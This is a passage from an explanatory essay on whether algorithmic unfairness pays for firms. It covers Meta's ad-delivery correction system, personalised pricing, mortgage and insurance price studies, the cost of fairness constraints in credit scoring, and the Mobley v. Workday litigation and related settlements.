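where the shares are shares of views. If men make up 50% of eligible views but 40% of actual views, the variance is 0.1, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the views from women to men. It does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids as the ad runs. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the variance by sex has to be no more than 10% in 91.7% of ads. The target for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes, is 81%.

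Meta introduced the system for housing ads in 2023 and later extended it to job and credit ads, as *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) describes. To test it, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as hair care and golf, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

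Advertisers paid for the improvement, because the system reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost per person by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it, which is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe. The system also had little effect on ads labelled as job or credit ads. The hair-product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 55% to 60% Black with a job or credit label, and 43% to 44% Black with a housing label.

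The settlement also measures variance by views instead of people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero if the eligible audience were half men and half women. Imana and colleagues found that dividing an advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Some of the extra cost therefore comes from Meta's design.

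It is less clear how the system works today. The outside reviewer, Guidehouse, published five reports between June 2023 and October 2024, but it checked figures that Meta supplied and received no information on costs. The Justice Department had announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Two months after that date, Meta's help pages still had special rules for housing, job and financial ads, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas (2026). Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, a guide for developers, states that advertisers in these categories must include all genders. But these targeting rules don't show whether Meta still corrects who sees the ads.

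Complaints have also continued in Europe. A lawyer for the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann says in an October 2026 Anadolu Ajansı interview, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that the Dutch human rights institute has confirmed sex discrimination in how Meta delivers job ads.

### Charging what people will pay

Firms can also profit from unequal prices. Under personalised pricing, a firm sets each customer's price based on how much they are willing to pay or how likely they are to shop around. Even a model that predicts both perfectly can produce higher prices for one group.

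Suppose an insurer spends $300 to cover any customer and considers two prices. It has 100 potential customers in each of two groups. People in group A compare many quotes, while people in group B have less time to do so or fewer insurers nearby.

| Price | Buyers in A | Profit from A | Buyers in B | Profit from B | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $360 | 80 | $4,800 | 90 | $5,400 | $10,200 |
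| $420 | 20 | $2,400 | 60 | $7,200 | $9,600 |

If the insurer has to charge everyone the same price, it charges $360 and earns $10,200. If it can set separate prices, it charges group A $360 and group B $420, and earns $12,000. In group B, 60 people then pay an extra $60 each and 30 go without cover, though people in group B cost no more to insure than anyone else. The insurer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, because it can use browsing behaviour or postcode instead.

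Equal prices don't always help the group that pays more. If 70 people in group B would buy at $420, the most profitable single price would be $420, and charging everyone that price would raise group A's price without lowering group B's.

Poorer customers do not always pay more. In *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) assume that richer people are less sensitive to price in health insurance, because they care more about the quality of cover, but more sensitive in credit, because they can pay cash or borrow elsewhere. A lender that prices by willingness to pay would then charge poorer borrowers more, on top of any charge for their higher risk.

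Thibodeau and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect profit-maximising firms to consider fairness voluntarily. They simulated a tax on profits that rises with the gap between groups in how likely they are to buy from the firm. The tax narrowed differences between groups in who went without insurance or credit, improving the researchers' measure of fairness by up to 16%. The customers were simulated, and real firms might find ways around such a tax.

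### Evidence from mortgages and car insurance

To show that a firm charges some groups more for reasons other than cost, researchers need to know what each customer costs the firm. They can come close to knowing this for many American mortgages, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee the loans against default. They charge the lender a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers who match on both therefore have about the same credit cost for the lender, so a difference in their interest rates probably reflects something else.

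*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. The estimate in an earlier draft was $765 million, the figure that Design Observer quotes. On loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps were about as large at online lenders that relied on algorithms as at other lenders. One likely explanation is that lenders charge more where borrowers shop around less.

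But interest is only part of a mortgage's price. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee called "points" in exchange for a lower rate. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) found that differences in points offset the racial gaps in interest rates on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. White and minority borrowers faced the same choices but picked different combinations of rate and points. At least in that market, a gap in interest rates doesn't prove that lenders made more money from minority borrowers.

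The price gap is larger in car insurance, but the information on cost is weaker. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) used 2017 quotes from 34 Illinois insurers for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, a clean record and a Toyota Camry. Only her postcode varied. Her average quote was $482 a year in areas where most residents were not white and $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35.5%. The cost of claims per vehicle was only 11.6% higher in the mostly non-white areas. After Huang and Hooker adjusted for claims and for whether the postcode was in Chicago, the gap ranged from $34 to $158 a year depending on the insurer.

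Huang and Hooker argue that regulators' usual tests are poorly suited to this kind of data. An ordinary significance test assumes that prices are fair, so an insurer can pass just because the sample is small. Huang and Hooker reverse the burden of proof. An insurer passes their test only if the data show that the price gap is within a limit fixed in advance, here 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and that the ratio of prices is also within a set limit. All 34 insurers failed.

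A second test checks for proxies. The auditor estimates how strongly prices follow claims costs, then repeats the estimate with the racial make-up of each area included. If the estimate changes a lot, claims costs were partly standing in for race. The standard formula treats the two estimates as independent, although both use the same prices, which makes the change look much less certain than it is. That formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the formula corrected, the change was statistically significant for all of them, and for 16 it also exceeded Huang and Hooker's 10% threshold.

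These results don't show why the prices differ. The claims data were a few years older than the quotes and covered all insurers together, and the industry argued that they were a poor guide to any one company's risk. Some of the gap may reflect costs that Huang and Hooker could not see. They also warn that fairness in an insurer's cost model may not carry over to its prices. The insurer in the example above correctly predicts a cost of $300 for everyone, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with its cost model and would have to test the final price to detect the unequal treatment.

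### When unfairness pays

Unequal treatment is profitable when the firm's predictions are accurate, the people it harms are not valued customers or can't leave, and no penalty follows. In the symbols of the earlier sections, it pays when

G > N × d × m + qL

Here G is the firm's yearly gain from treating people unequally, N × d × m is the yearly margin it loses when affected customers leave, and qL is the expected yearly cost of a penalty.

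If group B in the insurance example had 100,000 potential customers, the insurer would gain $3.6 million a year from the 60,000 who paid the higher price and lose $1.8 million from the 30,000 who left. If the penalty were $10 million, unequal pricing would still be profitable unless the chance of a penalty was above 18% a year. The careers website would lose close to nothing from customers leaving, because women who never see an ad can't stop using the site.

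Accuracy matters most when a firm decides whom to accept, because wrongly refusing a customer loses the sale. It matters less when the firm sets prices. The lending platform that Coots and colleagues studied seems to have overestimated women's risk, and it earned more from the women who accepted its rates.

Defenders of the business case can reply that such profits won't last. If group B pays $420 for cover that costs $300 to provide, a rival can charge $360 and take those customers. This reply is strong when people pay more because they have few insurers to choose from, since high profits attract new insurers. It is weaker when they pay more because they don't compare prices, since they may never see the rival's offer. A service that automatically compared quotes for them would help more than another insurer would.

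Better information can also end statistical discrimination, because a rival with a more reliable test can hire the good workers whom others reject. Arrow's version is more durable, because if people in group B haven't trained, a better test will only show that they haven't.

In advertising, a rival gains nothing by correcting the imbalance as long as women cost more to reach. The state agency's ads were still going mostly to men in 2024, six years after Lambrecht and Tucker's paper. Meta began correcting its housing ads only after the government sued it.

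## What a fairness constraint costs

Claim 4 is that unfairness costs a firm more than fixing it would. Part of the cost of fixing it is the profit a firm gives up when it accepts a fairness constraint, a limit on the differences between groups. A lender can use simple arithmetic to see how this cost grows.

### Why the first steps are cheap

Suppose a lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default. A loan to someone who repays with probability p earns, on average,

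100p − 400(1 − p) = 500p − 400

The lender's expected profit on a loan is zero when the probability of repayment is 0.8, so it approves anyone with a probability of 0.8 or more. It would lose $5 on average by lending to someone at 0.79, and $50 by lending to someone at 0.70.

The lender then lowers the threshold for one group by d. Let n be the number of applicants in that group per unit of probability. If n is 20,000, for example, 200 of them have a probability between 0.79 and 0.80. The lender makes nd extra loans. The average new borrower is d/2 below the break-even point, so each loan loses an average of 500 × d/2, or 250d. In total,

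loss = nd × 250d = 250nd²

| Threshold for the group | Extra loans | Total loss | Loss on the last 1,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| 0.70 | 2,000 | $50,000 | $37,500 |
| 0.65 | 3,000 | $112,500 | $62,500 |

Doubling the cut in the threshold quadruples the loss, because the lender makes twice as many extra loans and loses twice as much on each, on average. If applicants are equally common at every probability of repayment up to 1, the lender originally earned $200,000 from this group. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 costs 6% of that, and lowering it to 0.70 costs 25%. A manager who rejects fairness because full equality is too expensive may therefore overlook a partial improvement that costs little.

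The example assumes that the lender estimates probabilities correctly, makes the same profit on every repaid loan and the same loss on every default, and starts at its most profitable threshold. If its threshold had been 0.85, lowering it to 0.80 would have earned an extra $12,500. The British lender that refused profitable immigrants was also too strict. The example isn't a recommendation to set separate thresholds for groups, which is illegal for some decisions in some countries.

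The same arithmetic explains why firms may be tempted to level down, a risk that *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) also analyses. Suppose the lender wants to close a gap of 2,000 approvals between two groups, and n is 20,000 in both. Lowering one group's threshold by 0.10 costs $50,000. Lowering one group's threshold by 0.05 and raising the other's by 0.05 costs $25,000, but it denies loans to 1,000 people who were good risks.

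### Experiments with credit data

In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) measured the cost by comparing eight fairness methods with unconstrained models on seven sets of loan records. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 307,511 applicants. The protected group was applicants under 25, who made up 2% to 20% of each dataset.

The measure of unfairness was the difference between the two groups' error rates, averaged over wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. A lender could bring this gap below 20 percentage points for less than one cent per euro lent, which reduced profit by an average of 4.91% compared with the most profitable model. Closing the gap completely reduced profit by more than 35%.

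A gap of just under 20 points is still large. The lender in the first section refused good applicants more than twice as often in group B as in group A, but its gap by this measure is about 18 points, so it would already meet the target.

The choice of method also made a big difference.

| Method | What it does | Change in profit | Reduction in error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | Penalises the model in training if predictions depend on the group | −4% | 9% |
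| Meta-fairness algorithm | Limits the ratio between the groups' results in training | −7% | −21% |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters the features so that they don't reveal the group | −11% | 5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model to defeat a second model that guesses the group | −14% | 3% |
| Reweighting | Changes how often each combination of group and outcome appears in the training data | −23% | 61% |
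| Platt scaling | Recalibrates the scores within each group | −27% | −108% |
| Reject option | Changes uncertain decisions in favour of the protected group and against the other | −31% | 75% |
| Equalised odds processor | Adjusts the cutoffs to match error rates | −60% | −11% |

*Averages over the seven datasets. A negative reduction means that the gap grew.*

Three of the methods lost money and made the error gap worse. The 4.91% figure comes from the best combinations of method and model, which Kozodoi and colleagues identified from their results on the test data. A lender that had to choose a method in advance would probably do worse.

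The percentages also depend on how the researchers calculated profit. They assumed that a good loan earns about 27 cents per euro and a default loses about the same on average, whereas the lender above loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. A lender with such thin margins could lose a larger share of its profit. The researchers also subtracted the interest a lender misses by refusing good borrowers, which would not appear as a loss in its accounts.

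Fang and colleagues found that a lender could stay profitable while improving greatly on a different measure of fairness. This measure is based on how much rejected applicants would have to change to get a loan. If one applicant needs $200 more income and a similar applicant needs $400 more, the second faces a higher barrier even if the lender's error rates are equal. On mortgage data, one method cut the gap between women and men by more than half with modest changes to the predictions. Another cut it by over 90% but weakened the predictions more. The lender's risk-adjusted return fell with both methods but stayed positive.

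A lender may not need to constrain the whole model if a few variables cause most of the disparity. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin and colleagues first test whether a model treats groups differently by more than chance would explain. They then chart how each variable relates to the measured unfairness, identify the variables responsible, and use them to improve the balance between fairness and performance. If a variable adds a lot to the disparity and little to accuracy, the lender can drop it without hurting performance much.

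Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy in public policy. But profit can fall even when accuracy doesn't. A lender that wrongly approves one more defaulter and correctly approves one more good borrower is just as accurate, but makes $300 less.

### What a trade-off curve shows

Researchers often plot the most profit a firm can make at each level of fairness. On this curve, called the Pareto frontier, a firm can't improve fairness without losing profit or increase profit without losing fairness. Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for a wide range of fairness measures, every point on the frontier comes from a decision rule that applies a threshold for each group to people's probability of success.

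Suppose the constraint applies to approval rates, and the lender approves someone with a repayment probability of 0.75 but refuses someone in the same group with a probability of 0.85. Swapping the two decisions leaves the group's approval rate unchanged and earns an extra $50 on average. The lender can keep making such swaps until everyone it approves in the group has a higher probability than everyone it refuses, which is the same as using a threshold.

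Firms can use the result as a benchmark for any method. Wilms and Heitz compared thresholds with a published method for training fair models, using American census data on income. The thresholds were more accurate at the same level of fairness. The published method was less accurate even when neither approach was constrained to be fair, so some of the accuracy it appeared to lose to fairness was lost because the method was inefficient. The same may be true of some of the methods Kozodoi and colleagues tested.

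The published method had no access to group membership, but its decisions still came close to using a separate threshold for each group. Other features can stand in for group membership, so a firm that removes the group column from its data can't assume that the resulting model applies one standard to everybody.

A lender needs only the distribution of repayment probabilities within each group to draw the curve, so it can estimate the cost of a fairness target before building a new model. But the curve covers only one fairness measure at a time and assumes the lender's information about applicants stays the same. More informative credit records could improve both profit and fairness.

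The most profitable way to meet a fairness target can also be perverse. Some fairness measures are based on how much a decision helps or harms each person. In one of Wilms and Heitz's simulations, the most profitable way to narrow the gap in average benefit beyond a certain point was to make the better-off group worse off, by refusing its members who were most likely to succeed and approving those who were least likely to.

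A curve can also show a cost that doesn't exist. Suppose a lender wrongly records one in five of group B's good borrowers as defaulters because they paid late, though in full. An applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.9 then appears to have a chance of 0.72. According to the records, the lender loses $40 by approving this person, but it actually gains $50. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that requiring equal opportunity, which means approving the same share of good applicants in each group, can make a model as accurate as possible under several kinds of bias in the training data. A developer who judged that model against the biased records would wrongly conclude that the requirement had made it less accurate.

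### Searching for a fairer model

A firm may be able to reduce a disparity at no cost by choosing a different model that is just as accurate, because equally accurate models can make errors about different people. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in each group would repay.

| | Approved, A | Approved, B | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
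| Model 1 | 55 | 45 | 10 in A, 20 in B | 5 in each group | $5,000 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 50 | 15 in each group | 5 in each group | $5,000 |

Both models classify 160 of the 200 applicants correctly, but only Model 2 approves the groups equally. Switching from Model 1 to Model 2 doesn't change the lender's profit, though the lender refuses five more good borrowers in group A.

Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises partly from random choices in training. Such choices also made Cooper and colleagues' 100 versions of a model for predicting reoffending disagree. That instability is a fault, but it gives a developer more models to choose from. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) adds that two models can make identical predictions in different ways. In one credit-scoring example, gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income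 and tax history.

A less discriminatory alternative is a model or policy that serves the same business purpose about as well with less disparity. American law gives some firms a reason to look for one. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe a search that works like this:

1. The firm sets a minimum level of accuracy.
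2. It trains a model with a new set of random choices, and discards the model if it falls below the minimum.
3. It measures the difference in approval rates on records that it didn't use for training.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the expected improvement from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it, and then keeps the model with the smallest difference.

If each model costs $100 to train and the firm values a one-point reduction in the gap at $5,000, it should stop training new ones when it expects the next to reduce the gap by less than 0.02 points. The firm doesn't know in advance how much better the next model might be, so Hays and colleagues developed a way to calculate an upper limit on the improvement that is very likely to hold. A firm could show this calculation to a court as evidence that it had searched long enough.

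On public credit and housing data, the benefits of retraining shrank quickly. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. A firm might then do better to look for different features or collect more data.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, identify several limits to searches for fairer models. A lender that predicts repayment perfectly, for example, has no equally good alternative, though they show that less accurate models usually leave some room for improvement. They also prove that finding a fairer model without losing performance can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but argue that this is unlikely to prevent useful searches in practice.

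It is also easy to find a model that only looks better. Someone who already knows which past borrowers repaid could write a rule that approves exactly those borrowers in the old records and everyone in a newer set of applications. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity on the new ones, but would be useless to a lender. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts need to look beyond a proposed alternative's measured results and judge whether it is reasonable, including whether it is much more complex than the original model.

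A milder version of this problem affects firms that search honestly. If a firm trains 60 models that are all equally fair, one will have the smallest measured gap by luck. The firm should check its chosen model on new records before claiming an improvement.

### Could a fairness rule make firms invest less?

So far, the firm's information has been fixed. But firms decide how much to spend on data and better models, and a fairness rule could change that decision. *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Fu, Aseri and colleagues, 2022) argues that a rule requiring equal opportunity leads firms to invest less in accuracy, which can leave everyone worse off, including the group the rule is meant to protect.

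In this model, a firm chooses how much to invest in telling good applicants from bad ones. The same investment serves both groups but works less well for the protected group. Under equal treatment, the firm uses one cutoff for everyone. Under equal opportunity, it has to approve the same share of good applicants in each group, so it lowers the cutoff for the protected group and accepts more bad applicants. Investing in accuracy then earns the firm less than it does under equal treatment, so the firm invests less.

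The table applies their formulas to 100 applicants in each group, half of whom would repay. The lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $150 on a default. The other numbers are chosen to make the effect easy to see.

| Rule | Spending on accuracy | Good applicants approved, regular group | Good applicants approved, protected group | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | $3,802 | 67% | 50% | $156 |
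| Equal opportunity, same spending | $3,802 | 67% | 67% | −$260 |
| Equal opportunity, spending chosen by the firm | $935 | 16% | 16% | $43 |

If the firm kept its spending the same, the rule would help the protected group at the firm's expense. But it would then lose money, so it cuts its spending by three quarters. As a result, it can identify fewer good applicants in either group and approves far fewer people. The groups end up equal, but both are worse off than under equal treatment.

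The rule doesn't always harm the protected group. If a default cost $105 instead of $150, and the firm started from the same level of accuracy, the share of good applicants approved would rise from 50% to 57% in the protected group and fall from 67% to 57% in the regular group. Fu and colleagues find that the rule harms the protected group when the expected losses from lending to it are high enough compared with the expected profits. In their model, investment and profit fall in either case.

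These results depend on the model's assumptions:

- The firm is unprejudiced and would lose money by accepting everyone.
- Its predictions are less accurate for the protected group at any level of investment.
- It can't direct its investment towards one group.

Fu and colleagues support the assumption about accuracy with data from the lending site Prosper, where their best model was right for 73% of men and 65% of women. This gap doesn't show how quickly more spending would improve predictions for each group. Investment still fell when they extended their theoretical model to include competition, groups with equal default rates, or firms that learn from the people they approve.

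Other researchers reach the opposite conclusion. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argued that requiring equal error rates encourages firms to invest in better features and more data, because the firm then bears the losses from its own uncertainty. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) gives a possible reason for this effect. Without a constraint, errors in a small group's data don't affect decisions about anyone else, so the firm has little reason to correct them. A constraint ties decisions about the small group to decisions about the large one, so those errors make both worse.

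*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a job portal that has identified the best majority candidate, whose merit is 1. One minority candidate is slightly better, say 1.01, but the portal can't tell which one. All the other candidates have a merit of 0. A portal that maximizes expected merit recommends the majority candidate, and finding the best minority candidate would gain it only 0.01. If a fairness rule instead makes it recommend people according to their chance of being the best, it has to choose among the minority candidates at random. With ten of them, the average merit is about 0.1, so finding the best one would gain about 0.9.

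The two sides disagree mainly about what firms can invest in. In Fu and colleagues' model, a firm can invest only in accuracy for everyone at once. *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Fairness in Data-Driven Markets* (Elzayn and Fish, 2019) studies firms that invest different amounts in data about different groups. If a firm can collect better data on the protected group alone, a fairness rule may make that data more valuable. Fu and colleagues themselves conclude that reducing the difference in accuracy is better than adjusting thresholds. Their paper is a good reason to check how a rule affects spending on accuracy, but it contains no evidence that real firms have cut that spending.

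*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows that even if every firm meets the fairness constraint, different groups may not have equal chances in the market as a whole. Suppose two lenders each approve half of the good applicants in both groups. If the lenders decide independently about group A but always agree about group B, 75% of good applicants in group A get at least one offer, compared with only 50% in group B.

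### What the curves leave out

Trade-off curves usually show only the profit or accuracy that a firm gives up by changing its decisions. The firm also has to pay people to find the problem, test fixes and keep checking the model.

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes this work from 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in American finance. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated team. The team typically begins by rating each model's risk, with higher ratings for models that affect consumers more directly. Staff then check each variable for an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and for a close correlation with a protected characteristic such as race. Some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, where red variables are banned and yellow ones need further investigation.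 The riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, are also tested for unequal outcomes.

Installing a fairer model can be expensive too. Kozodoi and colleagues note that replacing a credit-scoring model may require a regulator's approval. Adjusting the scores of an existing model is easier, but the best such method in their experiments cost 31% of profit.

The number of loans affects these costs less than it affects lost profit. If an analyst who costs the lender $120,000 a year spends three months on a review, the review costs $30,000. That is more than twice the $12,500 that the lender in the first example loses by lowering its threshold to 0.75. A lender with ten times as many applicants would lose $125,000 from the same change, but might still spend only $30,000 on the review. Staff time may therefore be the largest cost for a small firm making a modest change. A bank that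 already has a fair-lending team will spend less on an extra review than a firm that has to hire its first specialist.

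## Whether the law makes unfair AI expensive

A firm that would lose money by making its model fairer may still want to if it expects to lose more in court. In the first section, we wrote that expected loss as qL, where q is the chance that somebody exposes a disparity and L is the damage that follows. For a lawsuit, we can break down both q and L further.

### What a lawsuit adds to the calculation

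Let c be the chance that somebody brings a claim in a given year, F the cost of defending it, w the chance that the firm loses or settles, and S what it then pays. The expected legal cost per year is

c × (F + w × S)

The firm pays F even if it wins. Testing and repairing the model lowers c and w, but rarely to zero.

Suppose a lender that doesn't fix its unfair model has a 5% chance of facing a legal claim each year and a 40% chance of losing if it does. Fixing the model would reduce these chances to 2% and 10%, but would cost $150,000 a year in staff time and lost profit.

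| Who sues | Defence | Payout | Expected cost, model left alone | Expected cost after repair | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant | $200,000 | $100,000 | $12,000 | $4,200 | $7,800 |
| A state regulator | $2 million | $10 million | $300,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| A large class of applicants | $10 million | $100 million | $2.5 million | $400,000 | $2.1 million |

*All figures are invented and are per year, except for the defence and the payout.*

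Fixing the model is worthwhile in the second and third cases but not in the first, though the model is equally unfair in all three. The firm's incentive to fix it therefore depends largely on whether applicants can sue together. Delay also helps the firm, which keeps the profit from the unfair model while the case goes on. A later payout costs the firm less too, since $10 million paid in five years is equivalent to $6.8 million today at an interest rate of 8%.

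American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination, intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one protected group more than others, and it doesn't require proof of intent. Developers rarely set out to exclude a group, so most claims about AI rely on disparate impact. The plaintiff has to show a significant disparity and prove that a specific practice caused it. The firm can usually defend the practice as serving a legitimate business need, but it may still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have served that need.

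This defence favours firms with valid models, though even they have to pay lawyers and statisticians to prove that the models are valid. A firm faces more legal risk if its model produces a large disparity and the firm has little evidence that the model predicts anything useful.

### Why applicants are suing a software company

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case that began in 2023, may show how large these costs can get for hiring software. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform and got none of them. He says that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., and that another of the jobs required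 much the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard.

Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday argued that the federal laws he relied on cover employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. But the same laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She ruled that Mobley could sue Workday as its customers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that they let it reject some applicants and advance others, which is traditionally part of an employer's job.

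At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the law did not cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin also refused to treat software differently from a person doing the same work, because employers could then avoid the law by automating their decisions.

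This matters for claim 3, that the firm bears the loss. If Lin's reading stands, a capable applicant whom biased software rejects can recover the loss from the vendor, which would otherwise rarely bear any of it. A vendor sells the same tool to many employers, so one fault can lead to a very large number of claims. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that employment lawyers and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, still hold employers responsible for bias in tools they buy.

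### How 15,000 people joined

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin reasoned that they shared one central question, whether Workday's AI has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. They could litigate that question together even though different employers might give the AI's recommendations different weight.

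The order does not establish that Workday discriminated. At this stage, a judge asks only whether the allegations are plausible, and the only effect of certification is that other people receive notice of the case. The judge examines the evidence more strictly later, when the defendant can ask to have the group broken up.

Workday had objected that the group might contain "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. Sellers reports that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through Workday's software in the relevant period, but that figure covers all rejections, including those by recruiters who never looked at an AI score.

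Lin then made several rulings in 2026 that kept most of the case alive:

- In March, HR Dive reports, she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees.
- In June, she held that California's discrimination law can cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software screens out people with health problems by using proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not received permission to add it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain.
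- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a page that tracks the case.

The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the data from its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney–client privilege protected it. Workday didn't have to produce its customers' applicant records either, because it had no legal right to demand them from the customers. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it gets the same protection. That protection lowers w in the formula above without making the model fairer.

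### The filings of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It also asked her not to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. People have to opt in to the existing age group, but an ordinary class includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. Workday says the proposed classes would "sweep in millions of applicants".

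Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It disputes that there was a common policy, because two companies built the three features at issue and each customer decides whether to switch them on. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the case data doesn't record it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

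Workday also points out that the plaintiffs who gave statements reported the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software did not cause their rejections. Most applications fail anyway, so if the software raised an older applicant's chance of rejection from 95% to 97%, a few people's accounts would not reveal it. Detecting an effect that small would require the applicant records that the plaintiffs have struggled to get.

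Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, each person will have to sue alone, and few are likely to, since a lawyer's fees could easily exceed what one rejected application is worth. If the group stays together and wins an average of $5,000 each, Workday will owe $75 million, less than 1% of the roughly $8.4 billion in revenue it reported for the year to January 2025. With the same average award, Workday would owe a class of two million people $10 billion, more than a year's revenue.

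### What firms have paid

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, so settlements are a better guide to what firms have actually paid.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. One of the lender's models used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general said this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had not adequately tested its models for disparate impact.

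SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million, including lawyers' fees, to settle claims by Black and Hispanic renters. The renters alleged that its scores counted their debts but ignored the housing vouchers that would pay much of their rent. Like Workday, SafeRent was a vendor whose customers made the final decisions.

The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 after the EEOC alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software applied fixed age limits rather than a pattern a model had learned. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the agency had never brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, though it filed a brief supporting Mobley.

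| Firm | Payment | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (housing ads, 2022) | $115,054 | About half a minute of its 2022 revenue |
| iTutorGroup (2023) | $365,000 | Less than $1,830 for each of more than 200 applicants |
| SafeRent (2024) | About $2.3 million | No public revenue figure |
| Earnest (2025) | $2.5 million | Under 2.5% of its parent company Navient's 2024 profit |

These payments are all far below the $10 million in the state regulator example. With a payout of $2.5 million, the lender's expected cost would be $150,000 a year if it left its model alone and $45,000 if it repaired the model. The $105,000 saving would not cover the $150,000 cost of repair.

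The payments understate the full cost, because the firms also paid lawyers and agreed to change how they work. Meta had to build a new system for delivering ads, and SafeRent agreed to stop scoring applicants who had vouchers for five years unless an outside body had validated the score. Firms also settle some disputes privately, and outsiders can't tell whether those payments are larger. But based on the public record, a manager has little reason to expect a ruinous penalty, at least until a court decides a case like Mobley's.

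### The credit rule without disparate impact

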